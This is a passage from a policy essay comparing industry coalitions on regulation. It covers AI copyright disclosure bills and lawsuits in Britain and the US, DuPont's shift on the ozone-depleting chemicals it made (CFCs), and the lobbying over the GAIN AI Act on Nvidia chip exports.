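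By 2 June Kidron was asking for much less. The amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) would have required a minister to state the scale of copyright infringement by AI developers and to bring forward a draft bill. A minister warned the Lords that if they kept insisting, the whole bill could fall, including help for bereaved families, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. On 11 June the two houses agreed on a final text without the disclosure duty, and the government promised an economic impact assessment and a report on AI and copyright within nine months.

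The rights holders had not won the change they wanted, but they had stopped one that would have hurt them. When the report appeared in March 2026, the government no longer preferred the opt-out plan, though the law firm Osborne Clarke noted that all options remained open.

Britain still has no disclosure duty in late 2026. More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition for one, *Protect creators' rights*, and the government replied in August that it would look at "best practice". In October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked when the government would start the consultation on digital replicas it had promised for the summer.

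### Training data and digital replicas in Congress

The TRAIN Act, an American bill, would let copyright owners find out whether an AI developer had used their work. According to Congress.wiki's *TRAIN Act*, an owner would swear to a reasonable belief that the developer had trained on the work, and a court clerk would then issue a subpoena for the records. The owner would have to keep the records confidential. If the developer refused to hand them over, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

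The senators behind the bill are two Democrats, Peter Welch and Adam Schiff, and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. According to Welch's *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025), the bill's supporters include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, several songwriters' organisations and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies.

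The bill helps claimants but is of little use to safety evaluators. Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks TRAIN Act of 2025* (2025) explains that a developer has to reveal only the training material that contains the claimant's own works. A songwriter could learn that a model had trained on twelve of her songs, but she would learn nothing about the rest of the data and couldn't share what she found out. This narrow scope protects trade secrets and probably makes the bill easier to pass, but it leaves out nearly everything safety campaigners would want.

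A House version appeared in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Congress introduces subpoena rights for AI trained content*. The Senate bill was still in committee at the end of August, more than a year after its introduction.

California has already passed a broader disclosure law, AB 2013. Since January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted material. The description covers all the data, as the EU's summary does, but in less detail.

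The NO FAKES Act has gone further in Congress than the TRAIN Act and has much broader support. It would give everyone a federal right over their voice and likeness and let them sue over unauthorised AI replicas, whereas Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects voices in only one state. Backers of the NO FAKES Act include film studios, record companies and large technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026). The RIAA (2026) also lists child-safety groups, unions and AI developers as supporters, and OpenAI and YouTube endorsed the 2025 version.

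Developers can easily support this bill because it does not restrict training. A model trained on a million songs remains legal as long as nobody uses it to imitate a particular singer without permission. Other provisions also appeal to technology companies. The bill exempts some replicas on free-speech grounds, makes a platform liable only if it knows that a replica is unauthorised, and preempts future state laws on the subject, according to Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill*. Blackburn helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, but the preemption she is sponsoring here is much narrower. She and her Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, held dozens of negotiating sessions over the text, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

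The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act without opposition on 18 June 2026. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported California's workplace bill, had urged the committee to vote against NO FAKES because it thought the bill would make satire and commentary easier to suppress. Ted Cruz also asked whether the bill did enough to protect parody, Complete Music Update (2026) reported. Blackburn tried to pass it in the full Senate on 30 September, but Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Both NO FAKES and the TRAIN Act will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

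Replicas cause harm, especially through fraud and sexual abuse, and a right to sue may deter some of it. But the bill wouldn't affect what the most capable models can do in biology or computer security.

### The developers' fair-use argument

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

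Developers argue that training passes this test because a model learns statistical patterns from a book and normally uses them to write something else. Copyright does not cover facts, ideas or style, so a person may read detective novels and then write one. Courts let Google copy millions of whole books for its search engine because searching books serves a different purpose from reading them. Developers add that nobody could negotiate with the owners of billions of web pages, and that American companies would fall behind Chinese ones if they had to.

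Rights holders reply that an AI model, unlike a human reader, can produce a thousand competing novels a day. They also point out that some developers pay for licences, so rights holders lose potential sales when others copy their work without paying.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on these arguments within days of each other in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping millions of pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. But he thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for books written by people.

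If the developers are right, publishers would lose much of their legal reason to demand a list of works, though the safety case for disclosure would be just as strong. Campaigners who rely on copyright to get training data disclosed are therefore taking a risk, because one Supreme Court decision could leave their allies with little reason to keep demanding it.

### Settlements and licences

Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case before Alsup. The settlement covers about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees. The author and publisher usually share this payment. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, so damages for these books could have reached about $72 billion. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not give it a licence for future training or require it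 to change how it tests or releases its models.

The settlement gave authors a searchable list of the books it covered. They learned from it roughly what the TRAIN Act would let them find out by subpoena, but only because the lawsuit had reached the stage where Anthropic had to produce records.

News publishers have also sold licences. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the Times of London, signed an agreement with OpenAI in May 2024 that was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

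Such payments could make a publisher a weaker ally. A publisher that receives $50 million a year from a developer could lose that income if regulation ruins the developer. It also has less need for a disclosure law, at least against that developer, because it already knows the developer is using its articles. But it still wants strong copyright. If lawmakers made all training free in the second year of a five-year contract, the publisher might collect its remaining payments but would have much less to sell when the contract ended. Licensed publishers are therefore likely to keep lobbying for consent and payment, and to care less about disclosure.

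The first half of that prediction has held up so far. The Times and the Sun, both News Corp papers, joined the British front-page protest nine months after their owner signed with OpenAI. The New York Times kept suing OpenAI after licensing its work to Amazon. In music, Universal settled with the AI song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Udio and its competitor Suno the next month. Both companies belong to the RIAA, which was still campaigning for NO FAKES in June 2026 (RIAA, *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

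The second half is harder to check. NO FAKES doesn't regulate training, and the record companies endorsed the TRAIN Act before they settled, so their support for either bill can't show whether their licences made them less keen on disclosure. Trade associations also lobby for licensed and unlicensed members together, which hides any change in what a single company wants. A better test would be to compare what licensed and unlicensed publishers say about the same disclosure bill.

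Licences probably did little to reduce the support safety campaigners had for frontier laws such as SB 53, because publishers and record companies had never supported those laws much. The main exception was performers' unions, whose members' employers usually own the works and collect the licence fees.

### Publicity, parliamentary time and the cost of licences

Rights holders have brought AI regulation publicity that few safety groups could get on their own. In April 2026 more than 20 artists met Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch to support the NO FAKES Act and the TRAIN Act, according to Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists*. A famous singer's complaint that a company stole her voice is easier to understand than a researcher's concern about a model's behaviour during testing. Rights holders also have lobbyists and lawyers, and newspapers can make their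 case on their own front pages.

Publishers, film and music companies have used public sympathy almost entirely to campaign on copyright and digital replicas. Voters who distrust AI companies over their use of music may also support safety testing. British polls suggest public support for AI safety laws. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, cites one in which 85% of people wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. But he bases his case for a frontier regulator on hacking, biological weapons and the power of foreign companies, not on copyright.

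The opposite claim is that rights holders have taken up time that lawmakers could have spent on catastrophic risks. The best evidence for it comes from Britain. Labour promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but it has not done so. In June 2025, as the Lords and Commons argued over Kidron's amendments, ministers were reportedly planning to postpone the law again and combine it with copyright in a larger bill.

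In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, used copyright as a reason not to legislate. He told the Labour conference that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer who thinks Narayan overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil lawsuit from the owner, and a developer that bought the licences could train any model.

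Even if Narayan were right, the law would only prevent training in Britain. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its main claim over the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. Onward's *Permission to learn*, a think-tank paper against strict licensing, predicts that developers would respond to such rules by training elsewhere and paying British rights holders very little. People in Britain would still use the resulting models and face any dangers they posed.

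However, copyright was probably more of an excuse for delaying the frontier bill than a cause of the delay. The government had already delayed the bill by early 2025 for fear of a backlash from the Trump administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. One source told the Guardian that ministers had a bill ready before Christmas 2024 but worried that it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Kidron's amendments were attached to a data bill that Parliament would have debated anyway. In the EU, the copyright duties passed in the same law as the duties on models with systemic risk, and neither seems to have delayed the other.

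Compulsory licensing could also favour the largest developers. If licences for a good set of training data cost $500 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million could not afford them. Large developers might then support the rule, as in Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs, and publishers would have fewer customers to bargain with.

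No law in the three places yet requires such licences. The Anthropic settlement is also weaker evidence of this danger than its size suggests. Investors had valued the company at $183 billion a few days earlier, so it could pay $1.5 billion where a small competitor would have gone bankrupt. But the payment was for pirating books, and Alsup had ruled that Anthropic could legally buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $10 a copy, the 480,000 books in the settlement would have cost less than $5 million.

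## DuPont and the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals

DuPont, an American chemical company, came to support a rule against one of its own products, while most of the industries described so far supported rules that restricted other companies. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, cleaned electronics and put the bubbles in insulating foam. DuPont fought limits on CFCs for more than a decade, then backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that eventually ended their use.

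CFCs are not toxic, and they are so stable that nearly all the gas released by the early 1970s was still in the air. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy thousands. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

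### From resistance to a phase-out

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study that company officials assisted, reports that DuPont had more than half of the American capacity for making CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results of research that it and other producers were funding, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans. *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, quotes the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "utter nonsense" in 1975.

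In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large brands followed. US federal agencies then banned most aerosol uses, but European governments largely did not. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and had more factories than they needed. For more than a decade, they couldn't raise prices faster than inflation.

In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the proposal, but the threat to its business soon passed. New scientific reports cut the predicted ozone loss from as much as 16% to between 2 and 4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont had by then identified several possible substitutes, but it stopped funding research on them because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while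 CFCs were available.

In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. It soon became known as the ozone hole. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence using up-to-date production figures. CFC use was growing again, and in almost every scenario they tested, continued growth caused significant ozone loss. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should not rise further.

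That September DuPont published its new position. The company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but considered it "prudent to limit" them worldwide through a United Nations protocol. It said substitutes could be available in volume in about five years if producers had the right incentives. The Montreal Protocol, signed a year later, required countries to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported it, although the company would have preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. EPA and environmental groups had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years.

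Early in 1988 three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise to stop producing CFCs. The company's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March, saying that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists that included McFarland, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7 to 3% of its ozone, and up to 6% in winter. Within a week DuPont's managers agreed to give up CFCs altogether, and the company announced the decision on 24 March.

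### What DuPont stood to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that profit explains much of this change. CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of DuPont's revenue, and earned low margins after the aerosol ban, so the company could afford to lose them. Producers expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times the price. The substitutes were also harder to make and needed plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete.

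Suppose a producer sells 100,000 tons of CFCs a year and earns $75 a ton, for a profit of $7.5 million. A ban halves demand because some customers find other methods, but the producer earns $2,000 a ton on the substitute, so its profit rises to $100 million a year. If it spent $400 million on new plants, it needs four years at that profit to recover the money, and it will recover nothing if customers can go back to buying CFCs.

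The ban would therefore have to be lasting and worldwide. DuPont had learned from the aerosol ban what happened when only American producers faced restrictions. The treaty also bound European producers, and it barred members from importing CFCs from countries that had not joined.

Customers had little reason to resist. If a $600 refrigerator contains $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price adds $9, or 1.5%. Refrigerator makers and their customers worried more about keeping existing equipment running, so they wanted a gradual transition.

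DuPont could also have profited from a freeze on CFC production, even without selling substitutes. When a rule limits supply while demand grows, the price rises and existing producers collect the extra revenue. This profit was less helpful to the ozone layer because it would have lasted only as long as people kept buying CFCs. Congress removed much of it with a tax on CFCs that took effect in 1990.

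### Profit and the dates

Some scholars, including Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of the ozone treaty, doubt that expected profit was DuPont's main motive. They argue that the company responded to scientific findings, the threat of American regulation and diplomatic progress, and developed substitutes in earnest only afterwards.

The dates suggest that commercial advantage alone does not explain why DuPont changed its position when it did. By 1980 it already had low margins, a list of possible substitutes and European rivals with an unfair advantage. If these were enough to make it want a worldwide ban, it should have campaigned for one then. Instead it founded a lobby against regulation and shelved its research on substitutes. European producers suspected in 1986 that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, but a company planning to profit from substitutes would probably not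 have neglected them for the previous five years.

Its legal position had changed by 1986, however. In 1980 EPA had formally found that CFCs endangered the public, which obliged it to act. When it did not, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued and won a settlement requiring a decision on American CFC production by 1986, according to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*. NRDC naturally emphasises its own lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe also report that Steed and the head of the Alliance thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

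This threat makes the two explanations hard to separate, because it changed which policy was most profitable. DuPont might have done best with no regulation. But if the alternative was another ban that applied only in the United States, a treaty that also restricted its European competitors was much better for the company.

Profit is a poor explanation for DuPont's decision of March 1988. In the 20 days between Heckert's refusal and the announcement, the evidence of ozone loss changed but the likely price of substitutes did not. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect in the week of the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because the managers had already turned towards substitutes in 1986 and expected the panel's report to bring stricter rules. One vice-president also argued that a competitor would otherwise announce first and take the credit.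 The panel's report probably determined the date, while the earlier preparations allowed the company to decide in a week.

As with the scrubber rule, DuPont's financial interest is easier to see in the terms it wanted than in its support for the phase-out as a whole. It asked for a slow timetable and equal treatment of European producers. When governments met in London in 1990, developing countries wanted guaranteed access to the new technology. They received a fund to help pay for the transition, but the treaty did not require DuPont or its competitors to license their processes.

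The expected profits were also far from certain. DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC business was selling electronics manufacturers a CFC for cleaning circuit boards, and it had planned to sell them a replacement. Many manufacturers instead switched to water-based cleaning or changed their process so that the boards did not need cleaning.

The United States would probably have pressed for a treaty without DuPont, since EPA and the State Department already wanted one. But the negotiations were contentious, and Benedick (2005), who led the American delegation, recalled unexpected late opposition from within the administration. DuPont's admission that substitutes were only about five years away took away opponents' best argument, that the world could not manage without CFCs. This claim was much more convincing from the company that would have to produce the substitutes than it would have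 been from environmental groups.

### A treaty that governments could tighten

The negotiators knew that the first limits would be too weak. In April 1987, scientists comparing their models at a meeting in Würzburg, West Germany, concluded that every strategy they had examined would still lead to ozone loss, according to UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987).

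The treaty therefore required governments to convene expert panels and review its limits at least every four years from 1990. The panels only advise, but governments can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without asking every country to ratify the change, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. Governments strengthened the treaty six times between 1990 and 2007. The London meeting replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and later decisions brought the date forward for rich countries.

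DuPont now wanted faster action, and in 1991 its executives took new scientific findings to the head of the EPA and urged the agency to speed up the American phase-out of CFCs. President George H. W. Bush soon announced that production would end by the end of 1995. Coal producers could profit from scrubbers whether or not the air became cleaner, but DuPont's profit depended on the hazardous product disappearing, because it lost a sale of its new chemicals whenever a customer kept buying CFCs. Nvidia, for example, has no such incentive when governments restrict its most advanced AI chips.

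DuPont resisted ozone protections that threatened its own substitutes for CFCs. Some of these were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also destroy ozone, though much less of it. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40% of the demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and when environmental groups proposed banning many of them, it warned Congress that customers would keep using CFCs for longer. This was a reasonable argument for a temporary exemption, but it also served DuPont's commercial interests. Congress still limited HCFCs in 1990, with an eventual ban on the most widely used one, and governments added them to the treaty two years later. By then DuPont had accepted limits on the most harmful HCFCs.

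Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen since about 2000 by about a third relative to the level before the ozone hole. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), the tenth report by the treaty's scientific panel, expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

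The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of this trend, because it depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, covering an average of 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season. A scientist told NOAA (2026), the American oceanic and atmospheric agency, that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if the atmosphere still contained as much ozone-depleting material as in 2000.

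Independent monitoring has also helped enforce the treaty. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, which countries had reported as almost eliminated, were rising. They traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, and emissions then fell substantially.

### The greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs

Manufacturers also replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and hardly affect ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. A ton of HFC-134a, which carmakers adopted for air conditioning, causes about 1,400 times as much warming over a century as a ton of carbon dioxide.

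Even so, HFCs were much better for the climate than the chemicals they replaced. A ton of CFC-12, the older coolant, causes nearly eight times as much warming as a ton of HFC-134a. The 2022 assessment estimates that the treaty will avoid 0.5 to 1°C of warming by mid-century, compared with a world in which CFCs and similar chemicals had kept increasing by 3 to 3.5% a year.

Chemical companies had a distorting incentive to promote their own new products even where something cheaper and cleaner would do. German refrigerator makers began using isobutane, a hydrocarbon with very little effect on the climate, in the early 1990s after a Greenpeace campaign. American regulators did not approve it for household refrigerators until 2011. They had some reason for caution because isobutane is flammable, but no large producer stood to gain by pressing for a cheap gas that it could not patent.

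In the 2016 Kigali Amendment, governments agreed to reduce HFCs as well. Carbon News reports 164 ratifications, and the 2022 assessment estimates that compliance would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Producers again supported limits, for much the same reason as before. HFCs had become a cheap commodity, while DuPont and its American competitor Honeywell had developed newer coolants, hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly and cause little warming.

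American producers split according to what they sold. In 2015 EPA moved some HFCs from its list of safe substitutes to its list of prohibited ones, as JD Supra describes. Mexichem and Arkema, which made HFCs, challenged the decision in court. Honeywell and Chemours, the company that had taken over DuPont's coolant business that year, defended it alongside NRDC, which had sued over CFCs in the 1980s. The court ruled in 2017 that EPA lacked the power to make companies replace HFCs if they had already stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals.

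Congress gave EPA new powers in December 2020 through the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act. The air-conditioning industry's trade group then joined 35 other industry and environmental organisations in asking the agency to reduce HFCs, Courthouse News reported.

Chemours favored some alternatives to HFCs over others. In May 2017 its chief executive met Scott Pruitt, then the head of EPA, to discuss HFOs, in which the company had invested hundreds of millions of dollars. Chemours wanted the agency to help it promote HFOs and hold off more environmentally friendly options, according to The Intercept (2018), which cites records that the Sierra Club obtained.

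HFOs have also increased demand for carbon tetrachloride, an ozone-depleting chemical used to make some of them. The treaty bans most other uses of it but exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories turn into other products. Governments thought this exemption was safe because experts had estimated in the 1990s that well-run plants would leak only 0.5% of the material, and they expected its use to decline. Instead, reported use of ozone-depleting feedstocks rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and plants typically leak about 3.6%, according to Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*.

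At that rate, ozone-depleting chemicals over the middle latitudes would not return to their 1980 level until about 2073. If leaks were reduced to the 0.5% that governments originally assumed, the date would move up to 2066. Countries must report how much feedstock they produce and use, but the treaty still sets no limit on it.

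## Chipmakers, their customers and export controls

Unlike DuPont, the chipmaker Nvidia could not expect to profit from limits on its own products, because it makes money on every chip it sells, whoever uses it. Some of its largest American customers would prefer fewer chips to go to China. In 2025, these customers and some AI safety campaigners supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones.

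### Why safety campaigners care about chips

Chips are easier to control than trained models because officials can count them. Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them, and a government may never find out. A few companies design nearly all advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

The largest models also need many chips. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip in 2023, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might use 40% of that capacity. Training at the threshold would then take 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴), or 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, on one chip, or 100 days on 29,000 chips. It would be hard to buy that many unnoticed. But newer chips are faster, and better training methods keep reducing the computing a given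 ability requires, so controls on chips can only gain time.

Safety campaigners want to know where large groups of chips are because they could then identify who is able to train a dangerous model. Officials could check that those developers were following the rules, and two countries that agreed to slow down could verify that each was keeping its promise. This argument applies equally to data centres in the United States and China.

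The debate in Washington is mostly about China. The national-security argument is that China's military should not have the best American chips, and the trade argument is about who profits from selling them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wants to rein in AI development in general, said at a hearing in December 2026 that all Americans opposed letting the Chinese military use American AI against them, "no matter your view of AI regulation" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Campaigners who want limits on chips can find many more allies by talking about China than about dangerous models.

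However, the arguments lead to different rules. If 10,000 chips go to an American developer instead of a Chinese one, the world has as many chips as before. The change makes AI safer only if the American developer is more careful, or if a longer American lead gives developers time to be careful. It could make AI more dangerous if it speeds up whoever is already ahead.

### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the bill, and the Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It applied to sales to about two dozen "countries of concern", including China. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) explains that a chipmaker applying for an export licence would have had to give public notice of the sale and let American customers buy the chips first. The chipmaker would also have had to certify that no American orders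 were waiting and that it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing a backlog in the next 12 months.

Under the text, the government should also refuse export licences for the most powerful chips, those with a processing score of 4,800 or more, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. Nvidia's best chip of 2020, the A100, scores 4,992. Priority for American buyers therefore mattered most for weaker chips, such as those Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on exports to China.

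Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips of one type in a quarter. American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, order all 100,000, and Chinese companies order another 15,000. If Nvidia fills the Chinese orders first, an American company may wait three months for 15,000 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the delay would cost it 15,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × $2, or about $65 million in revenue. Under the bill, the American company would get its chips on time, and Nvidia would still sell 100,000 chips.

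Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill. According to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg article reprinted by TTNews, the bill would have preserved their access to hardware ahead of Chinese competitors. Amazon also designs its own AI chips, so restricting Nvidia's sales would have burdened a competitor as well as a supplier.

Yet Amazon and Microsoft had recently told investors that chips were not their main shortage. Amazon's chief executive said in October 2025 that the bottleneck might be electricity, though it might move to chips at some point. Microsoft's chief financial officer said the company had been short of space or power. Receiving chips sooner does little for a company that lacks the space or power to use them. But both companies could still have gained from Chinese competitors having fewer chips, and they might have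 needed priority access to chips later.

They may have cared more about another clause. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the bill exempted certain "trusted" entities from export licences, and that Amazon and Microsoft liked changes to the text. A large cloud company with data centres in many countries would avoid a lot of paperwork if it qualified. Yandle would look for a bootlegger's influence in this kind of detail. But there was also a good reason for the exemption, since Microsoft is less likely than an unknown reseller to smuggle chips.

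### National security and American leadership

The bill's supporters wanted chipmakers to "serve American buyers first", as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) quoted them, to relieve shortages and help American innovation. They seldom mentioned delivery dates. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that the United States could not use to "accelerate American R&D and economic growth". His group campaigns for AI safety rules, but this was an argument for faster AI development in America, which a cloud company could also have made.

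The argument is partly sound. If chips are scarce and the two countries are competing in a technology with military uses, who receives the next shipment affects national security. Microsoft's interest in earlier delivery does not make that reasoning wrong. But the bill would have protected American buyers more reliably than national security, because it would have given them priority whether they wanted the chips for weapons research or for generating advertisements.

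Nvidia also presented its commercial interest as a national one. A spokesperson said the company never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill's supporters would "surrender America's chance to lead in AI". The company dismissed the Biden administration's earlier AI Diffusion Rule as "doomer science fiction". That rule would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration cancelled it in May 2025, before it took effect.

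David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest version of Nvidia's case. He argued that if developers around the world write their software for American chips, they will keep buying those chips and the United States will keep some influence over them. If they can't get American chips, they will buy from the Chinese company Huawei, which will use the revenue to improve its own. Sacks judged any export control by whether it would maximise America's share of the world market, which is the same test a chipmaker would choose.

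### What Nvidia had at stake

Nvidia reported revenue of $130.5 billion for the year to January 2025. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for $17.1 billion, or 13%, and American customers for 47%. Nvidia sorts revenue by billing location, so its regional figures are a poor guide to where the chips go. Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, although Nvidia shipped less than 2% of its goods there.

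Nvidia's potential sales in China were larger than its actual sales there. In August 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that China could be worth about $50 billion to the company that year if it could sell competitive products there.

Senator Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, though that figure may include lobbying on other subjects. Losing 1% of its Chinese revenue would have cost Nvidia $171 million, more than thirty times the alleged spending.

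Huang's access to the administration probably mattered more than the money. In September 2025, Sacks was already urging Senate Republicans to drop the provision, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The White House's legislative office joined the effort in November, and officials called House leaders to ask them to oppose the bill. Huang met President Trump and lawmakers in early December, and news emerged that week that negotiators had left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill. The White House had been working against the provision for weeks before he arrived, and the House had never included it in its version of the defence bill, though some accounts give his visit most of the credit.

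### The case for and against the bill

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, an analysis by a trade lawyer at the Washington think tank, called the bill protectionist. Export controls were meant to keep the most advanced chips from China, but the bill would also have rationed weaker chips that China was otherwise allowed to buy. The analysis also argued that there was no chip shortage. A White House science official had said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The added paperwork could have delayed deliveries to all buyers, including American ones, and sent foreign customers to Huawei.

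Brookings objected that the mechanism would lower the price of American chips. Chinese buyers would hesitate to negotiate seriously if an American company could take the chips at the last minute, and foreign chipmakers would learn from public notices of pending sales what Nvidia's customers wanted. Brookings also argued that the certificates could lead to disputes. A chipmaker might honestly expect no backlog, then get one because a factory in Taiwan fell behind schedule, and regulators could later decide that it should have known. Brookings disclosed that its donors include Amazon and Microsoft, whose position its criticism opposed.

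Some of these objections weaken one another. If American buyers faced no shortage, they would rarely have used their right to buy first, and Nvidia could have signed the certificates without much trouble. In a shortage, Nvidia could have sold every chip in the United States. The bill would therefore have hurt Nvidia less than an outright ban. The harm would have come mainly from lower prices, legal risk and the loss of Chinese customers who wanted a dependable supplier. Someone who wants China to have fewer chips would count the loss of those customers as a benefit.

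The best argument for the bill was that it restricted exports only when Americans wanted the same chips. If the shortage was real, this made it a way to slow Chinese developers with fairly few drawbacks. It was a weak safety rule because it did not require anyone to test a model, report an incident or disclose the location of a large group of chips. Safety campaigners who supported it were relying on American developers to make good use of a longer lead.

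### Licences for sales to China

Days after Congress dropped the bill, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25% of the proceeds. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips but better than anything Chinese companies made. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would consider these sales case by case. Exporters had to certify that they would not cause shortages for American customers.

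Banks said that this rule contained the core principles of his bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). He had an obvious reason to claim a partial victory, but the rule's requirement to protect American supply does resemble the one in his bill. The cloud companies got part of what they wanted, although they had lost in Congress.

Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that the government granted H200 licences in May, but Nvidia said they had attracted little interest, and H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. The low sales weaken Sacks's argument, since permission to sell did not keep China on American chips. They also suggest that the GAIN AI Act would have blocked few sales. But Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's best products. They rented them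 in data centres abroad, and some smuggled them into China.

### The chip bills of 2026

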